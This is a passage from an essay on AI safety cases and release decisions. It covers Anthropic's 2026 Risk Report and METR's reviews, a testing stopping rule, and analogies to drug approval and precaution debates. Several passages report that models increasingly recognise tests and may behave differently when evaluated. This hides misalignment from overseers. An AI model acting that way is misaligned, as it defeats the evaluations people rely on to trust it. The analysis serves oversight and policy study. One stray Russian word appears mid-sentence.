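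Developers often also have no correct answer to score an AI against, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever it replaces. This argument can be reasonable, but it needs a fixed point of comparison. If a company compares each update only with the previous one and approves any that is up to 1% worse, the AI could be 82% worse than the first version after 60 updates.

A company can't list a hazard that nobody has thought of, but it can claim that it would notice a serious new harm within a stated time, that it could then stop, and that people would recover from whatever had happened by then. Each claim needs its own evidence. For the companion app, the first would need a yearly survey of users and a comparison group. The company should also write down in advance which survey result would make it withdraw the claim, because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

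### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a large real-world example. It covers models in use inside the company as well as released ones, including a "Model 2" that appears more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its misalignment chapter has eight numbered claims, many with supporting claims beneath them, followed by a list of limitations.

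One of the eight is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Its four supporting claims are worded more weakly, with "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But two of these, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment, must depend at least partly on how models behave in tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, which would weaken both.

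METR reviewed this chapter separately from the one on automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

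The chapter on automated research led to a sharper dispute. If AI speeds up AI research enough, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them, so Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold. SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the time before AI began to help. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic called a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

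In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR seems right about the wording "not yet". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and a reader who sees that wording would not know how close the call was.

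METR also made its own estimate, for which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

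The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts as missing. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

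The remaining evidence is mainly a benchmark trend. METR's main estimate is that the trend's growth is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. For the rest, readers have to trust METR. It took no payment and said where the redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

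An earlier review shows why it matters to judge a case separately from its conclusion. In February, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned about the model since its release.

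### A document written to persuade

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that this invites *confirmation bias*, because people who set out to show that a system is safe find evidence that it is. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

Her worry has a precedent in the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years.

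Defenders of safety cases can reply that every release depends on some argument, and that writing it down gives critics something specific to criticize. If the company had only announced its decision, nobody could have found the miscounted survey answer. A company can also use the document to admit things against its own interest. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the August report, in which Anthropic also downgraded its own verdict from February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because they disclose alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

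The filters also show the limits of reviewing a document. A careful reader can find a gap in the reasoning, but someone has to inspect the system to tell whether a filter is switched on. The August report includes a review of its misalignment chapter by Claude. That review may well catch mistakes, but it is weak independent evidence about whether models like Claude hide things.

Another criticism is that nobody has agreed how strong a case must be. "Somewhat unlikely" could mean 10% to one reader and 40% to another. Even at Sizewell, Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the regulator was, or needed to be, in the one-in-1,000 figure. A British study group later discussed a rule that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted it by the time they wrote. People can agree on how large a risk is acceptable and still disagree about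 how sure they must be that the risk is no larger. Putting numbers on the doubts would at least expose that disagreement. The numbers would be rough, since experts are known to judge very small probabilities poorly, but phrases like "somewhat unlikely" are also imprecise.

### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. It does not require them to prove that a model is safe, and it defines a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from a single incident, which excludes a slow rise in loneliness. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign its code of practice must also explain in writing why the remaining risks are acceptable,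 which comes close to a safety case. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none yet law, that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

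## When is it reasonable to stop testing?

A safety case can show how much doubt remains about a design, but someone still has to decide whether reducing that doubt a little more is worth another month's delay. A simple model can illustrate what that decision depends on, but no company should use it to set a release date.

### A stopping rule

The model needs four numbers:

- O, the prior odds that the design is harmful (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't)
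- d, the detection rate
- L, the loss from releasing a harmful design
- b, the benefit people lose for each month that a good design stays off the market

L and b must be in the same units. The model also assumes that tests raise no false alarms, that the company drops any design that fails, and that once testing stops, releasing the design is better than abandoning it.

A harmful design has a chance of e^(−dt) of getting through t months of testing, while a harmless one always gets through. After t clean months, the odds of harm have therefore fallen to O × e^(−dt). If the design is harmful, one more month has roughly a chance d of saving L. If the design is good, one more month loses b. Testing is therefore worth continuing as long as

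O × e^(−dt) × d × L > b

and the two sides become equal at

t = (1/d) × ln(O × d × L / b)

If O × d × L is below b, even the first month of testing would lose more than it gains, so there is no reason to test at all.

Suppose the prior probability of harm is 1%, the loss from a harmful release (L) is 10,000, and the monthly benefit of a good design (b) is 1. A harmful release would then do as much harm as a good design does good in 10,000 months. The variable d is a monthly rate, so if d is 1, testing would take one month on average to expose the harm.

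| Detection rate | Average time to expose a harm | Months of testing | Chance of harm at release | Expected cost of harm and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4.6 | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 23 | 0.1% | 33 |
| 0.01 | 8 years | 1 | 0.99% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 83 years | 0 | 1% | 100 |

With very good tests, a few months of testing is enough. Middling tests take longer but are still worth running. The longest sensible testing period is about 37 months, at a monthly detection rate of roughly 0.027. Very poor tests aren't worth the delay, because a month without finding a problem barely lowers the probability of harm. At a monthly rate of 0.001, ten years of clean results would lower it only from 1% to 0.89%.

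The evaluator in the last row is therefore right not to test, although her design is 100 times as likely to be harmful at release as the one in the first row. But if the design would be useful for five years, its benefits come to about 60 units, less than the expected loss of 100, so she shouldn't release it as it is. She could ask for a redesign that makes harm less likely, or restrict the design to uses that people can reverse. If the restriction cut L to 1,000, the expected loss would fall to 10 units. If neither option works, she should recommend against release.

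Testing can make the same design worth deploying if the detection rate is 0.1. After 23 months of testing without finding a problem, the expected loss has fallen to 10 units, and the design still has 37 months of useful life.

The last column also shows roughly how much a better test is worth. Raising the detection rate from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the expected cost from 100 to 33, so the improvement is worth up to 67 units, which is more than the design's benefits over five years. An evaluator with a poor test should usually look for a better one before running the poor one for longer.

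### Where the rule misleads

The inputs are guesses, and some affect the answer much more than others. An evaluator can't determine from the history of harmful products whether the prior should be 2% or 20%. With a detection rate of 0.1, a 2% prior calls for 30 months of testing and a 20% prior calls for 55. A tenfold error in the detection rate can matter even more, changing 23 months of testing to one.

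In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) show why this number is hard to estimate. They place an AI system's dangerous abilities on a scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The chance that testers find nothing above a certain level is e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between that level and the system's true level. If the true level is 10 and the tests between 8 and 10 have a sensitivity of 0.5 per step, S is 1, and there is a 37% chance that testers will rate the system no higher than 8. Bova and colleagues think evaluators can judge which levels have better tests but will usually find it hard to get accurate figures. The experiments with planted flaws gave very different rates for different methods and models.

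An evaluator who is unsure of the detection rate can't just use the average of her guesses. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The average is about 0.05, which gives 32 months of testing. But each clean month also makes it more likely that any harm is of the kind her tests can't find. Taking that into account, she should stop after about 17 months, with a 0.6% chance of harm remaining.

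The rule also assumes that the detection rate stays constant, which is wrong for delayed harms. Suppose a harm can't show for 24 months and then becomes obvious. Someone who looks only one month ahead would see no reason to test and would stop at once. But waiting the full 24 months would cost about 24 units and avoid an expected loss of 100. If the harm took ten years to show, waiting would cost about 119 units, more than the loss it would avoid. For slow harms, an evaluator should compare the cost of the whole study with its value, rather than judge each month separately.

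A company could also use the rule as an excuse. If its tests are poor enough, it can correctly calculate that running more of them would be pointless, and then release the design as if the calculation had shown that it was safe. So a reviewer should ask what a better test would have cost.

### Keeping options open

Most people would be more careful about cutting down an ancient forest than about closing a car park. Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave an economic reason for this caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce a project's net benefit, and some restriction on the project is then usually efficient. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming.

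Suppose, with invented numbers, that farming the land would be worth 60 in this period and 120 in the next, so clearing the forest now brings 180. The forest is worth 20 in this period. There is a 40% chance that scientists will find valuable species in it, which would make it worth 300 in the next period. Otherwise it will be worth 40. Deciding now to keep it for good brings 20 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 40, or 164 on average. If those were the only choices, the government should clear it.

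But the government could wait for the scientists' report, then keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't. That brings 20 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 120, or 212. Waiting is worth 32 more than the best immediate decision, and economists call this difference *quasi-option value*. It exists because the government can clear the forest later but can't restore a cleared one.

Waiting has this value only if the government learns something. If nobody studies the forest, waiting brings at most 164, less than clearing it now. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. *Information and the concept of option value* proves that, for all-or-nothing choices, the value of keeping the option open can't exceed the value of the information.

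Delaying a companion app's release for five years would reveal almost nothing about what five years of use does to people, because somebody has to use the app for its effects to appear. A small release that the company can end is therefore more useful, since it provides this information while most people are still unaffected. This approach works best for harms that stop when use stops.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD points out that money spent on climate policy may be impossible to recover, but the damage that warming does while governments wait to learn more is irreversible too. A hospital faces the same difficulty when it waits for better evidence on an AI system that finds cancers earlier, since women whom earlier detection could have saved may die in the meantime.

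Researchers have rarely measured how much this option value matters. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but its effect was much smaller than that of ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to people in other countries. If that holds for AI, a better estimate of the harm would often be more useful than a refined theory of waiting.

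*Radical Optionality* applies the idea to governments. It starts from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, with deep uncertainty about how. It argues for policies that would hold up across many futures, including building up the state's capacity to oversee AI systems. That capacity is a fairly cheap option, because a government that turns out not to need it has lost only the money.

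### How much proof does a drug need?

Medicine has the longest experience of weighing more evidence against delay. A drug trial can pass a useless drug or fail an effective one. By convention, trials keep the chance of passing a useless drug at 2.5% or less, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that limit should be to minimise the total harm to patients. They arrived at between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually much milder.

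In a working paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) described the method and its results for 25 diseases. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1 using American data on deaths and disability, and scored the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease. They assumed that a new drug was equally likely to work or not. They also counted the harm from delay, since each extra patient in a trial makes everyone else wait longer for an effective drug.

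| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per group | Best limit on the chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For patients with pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is about ten times as harmful as taking a useless one (0.71 against 0.07), so a drug is worth approving once the chance that it works is above roughly 9%. For prostate cancer, missing an effective drug is slightly less harmful than taking a useless one, so the chance that it works should be above about 58%. The threshold is lower for pancreatic cancer because a dying patient has much less to lose.

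The same logic suggests different standards for different AI designs. A system that chooses treatments for people with untreatable cancers could reasonably go into use on much less evidence than a companion app for healthy teenagers would need. But the drug model leaves out the harms that are hardest to test for. It allows a drug only two results, a benefit or no benefit with ordinary side effects, so it can't account for a drug like DES, which did its worst harm to the patients' daughters.

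Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual standard to find which disease it would suit. For a trial with a 90% chance of recognising an effective drug, that was a rare, mild disease with about 17,500 American patients and a severity of 0.02.

The stopping rule can also be used to work out the loss implied by a company's decision to stop. If a company stops after two months, with a 1% prior and a detection rate of 0.1, it is acting as if the loss from a harmful release would be no more than about 1,200 months of the product's benefits. If its own safety staff estimate the loss at 10,000 months, it has stopped too early. This check compares the company's decision with its own beliefs, so nobody needs to know the true loss.

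Regulators have begun to allow some of this flexibility. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance would permit some trials with no fixed limit on false positives. The company would need the agency's agreement in advance and would have to justify the trial design by its performance across many scenarios.

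### Deaths from delay

Evidence from drug approval shows that delay can kill many people. In 1992 Congress set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration's decisions and let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under this law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took 56,000 at most. They call the второй figure an extreme upper bound because they blamed the law for every drug that companies later withdrew and assumed that those drugs helped nobody.

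The comparison favours speed by at least three to one, but the upper bound covers only drugs that companies withdrew. If a drug slightly raised the rate of a common disease and nobody noticed, it stayed on sale and its victims aren't in the total.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found a drawback of the same law. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short their final discussions, such as those about warning labels. They accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Both results can be true, because extra reviewers can speed up the whole process while a fixed deadline makes the last few weeks of it worse. An AI company with a fixed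 launch date has the same deadline problem, whether or not it has enough reviewers.

*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimated that each year cut from a cancer drug's development could have saved a median of 79,920 years of life worldwide. It took 27 trials of treatments that had lengthened patients' lives and multiplied each gain in survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. The figure is an upper limit for drugs that work, because it assumes that everyone who died of the disease could have had the treatment. It is also a poor guide to the average new drug, because only successful trials were included. Delays do occur, however. Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs Leads to Potential Loss*, found that Europe approved 12 cancer drugs an average of 242 days later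 than the United States.

Critics of the Food and Drug Administration say it has an incentive to approve drugs too slowly. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, argues that newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one are in an "invisible graveyard". *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that a law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety.

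Regulators see the victims of quick and unusual harms. They are likely to give too little weight both to people who die waiting for a product and to people whom it harms slowly, because both groups are hard to see. No newspaper would have written about a few extra breast cancers from DES, for example. For an AI tutor or companion, the people harmed slowly could easily outnumber those who die waiting.

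### Precaution and its critics

The *precautionary principle* has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The stopping rule leads to much the same conclusion, since a 1% chance of harm can justify two years of testing if the harm is large enough. The strong version, which a group of scientists and campaigners set out in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new.

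Nobody can prove before release that ten years of using a chatbot will do no harm, so a strict reading of the strong version of the precautionary principle would ban chatbots. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such a principle would also ban its own application, because precautions carry risks too. A hospital that refuses an AI system for reading mammograms until someone proves it harmless will miss cancers the system would have found. Sunstein still accepts extra caution about catastrophes. Defenders of precaution can reply that the burden of proof needn't mean certainty. They can also reply that without it, companies have little reason to look for harms they would rather not find, and the history of leaded petrol supports them on this point.

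The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for the other side in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try anything until they can show it won't go wrong. He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes, so a society that forbids the trials also loses the knowledge. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime, so banning it for the immediate risk would leave people with weaker hearts.

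Wildavsky contrasted resilience with *anticipation*, predicting dangers and preventing them. Anticipation works when people know what is coming. He thought that people who don't know waste resources guarding against the wrong dangers, and would be better off with wealth and general skills that help in any emergency.

His argument depends on errors being small, visible and survivable. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) cites a recent report's view that extreme risks from AI could be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from. CFCs pose a different difficulty for his argument, because people used them for decades with no sign of error. Trial and error can work for slow harms only if somebody measures the errors.

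### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply Wildavsky's side of the argument to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the kind of calculation that the stopping rule requires, at least for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It can even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it from terrorists, but one flaw could then affect everybody.

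They recommend resilience instead, which for them includes preparing before harm occurs. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and better defences for the systems that attackers target. They call many of these policies "no regret" because they would help however AI turns out. They also want policymakers to avoid restrictions on freedom that reasonable people could reject, which rules out bans based on a contested forecast.

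Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) return to the question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what it will be able to do, and that this justifies stopping some releases. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want stronger justification when a restriction rests on predicted harm, falls on people who aren't doing the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They also doubt that restrictions gain much time, since openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They point out that when the internet brought new kinds of attack, people responded with better software and rewards for finding flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers.

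They admit that this transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also say governments neglect resilience because it requires cooperation between many agencies, new laws and several years of spending, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities are fair, but a company still judges the odds when it chooses a release date, even if it doesn't write them down. Working backwards from that date with the rule shows what odds it implies. They are also quite optimistic about what early use reveals. They expect a system with dangerous tendencies to fail in less important jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they regard deception as an engineering problem. Since they wrote, models have become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in minor jobs is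 weaker evidence of how they will behave in important ones.

Their approach is strongest where the testing rule can't help, when no affordable test can find a harm. A duty to report incidents and a yearly survey of users would still help people notice the harm sooner. This lowers L, the loss from releasing a harmful design, without anyone having to predict what the harm will be. Resilience helps much less with harm that can't be undone. If a companion app left a generation of teenagers with fewer friends, parents would learn of it through a good early warning system, but the teenagers couldn't repeat their school years.

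### Tolerable risk and consent

The stopping rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries a weakly tested drug takes the risk and receives any benefit. But when a company releases a powerful AI system, it takes most of the profit while the risk falls on everyone.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a much more capable AI model to a dangerous taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström thinks releasing the model is worse because nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more lives are at stake, and, unlike the taxi passengers, the people at risk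 are not asked first.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. Crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war, and people still cross streets. So there must be a highest tolerable probability of catastrophe, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called a person's *Faust parameter*. Aaronson put his own at 2% for human extinction from AI, because he hopes AI would protect people from other dangers. Häggström won't name a figure. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. He believes the present risk is at least 10%, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small.

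He warns against applying the limit, whatever it is, to each release separately. If every new model carried a fresh 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ is 0.49). To keep the total at 2%, each of those releases could carry only about 0.06%. The total might stay close to 2% if the 2% reflects doubt about something the models share, such as whether one training method is dangerous, because each safe release would then be evidence that the next is safe. But each generation is also more capable than the last, which brings some new risk.

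Informed consent, as used in medicine, is hard to apply to AI. A patient who understands the risks can agree or refuse. If all eight billion people could veto an AI model in this way, nobody could release one, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that people now rely on. But if people can't each refuse, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is misleading to speak of informed consent. Häggström concludes that companies need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a main issue and voters know about it. He thinks no country has held such an election.

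Adults can consent to much of the risk of using a companion app if the company tells them that nobody knows its effects over five years. Their consent covers that uncertainty, but it doesn't cover effects on people who never agreed to them, such as friends who see less of the user. A 13-year-old can't judge what the app might do to her by 18, and by the time she can, those effects have already happened. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for children than for adults, even if the detection rate and the size of the harm are the same.

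### When to build more advanced AI

Some economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole technology. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and that people can stop after T years and keep what they have gained. He values a year of life at about six times a year's spending. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, they should choose T to maximise

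e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The best length of time to use the AI depends on the chance of surviving and how well off the survivors are. If the benefit of money grows with its logarithm, the best choice is 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, in which extra money matters less to people as they get richer than the logarithm implies, the best choice is about four and a half years, with a risk of around 4%. The acceptable risk rises again if AI would also cure fatal diseases, because using it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

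Two people who agree about the danger and the growth can still reasonably disagree about when to stop testing, because in the model the answer also depends on the value of money to people 55 times richer than anyone today. Nobody can measure that value, so a government can't use the model to determine which answer is right.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous, and a disaster may be hard to reverse. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, early mistakes would do more damage when the technology improves faster, so it should spread more slowly, whereas most companies release a product faster when it is improving quickly.

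In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive now. All of them will die without some great medical advance, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, a fairly high risk is worth taking. Häggström would presumably object that the people put at risk have not consented, and the argument gives no weight to people not yet born. Even so, Bostrom often favours a short pause after the system exists but before its full release. Safety researchers can learn most at that point, because they no longer have to guess what the system will be like. The detection rate in the stopping rule should therefore be highest then, unless the system has learned to recognise their tests.
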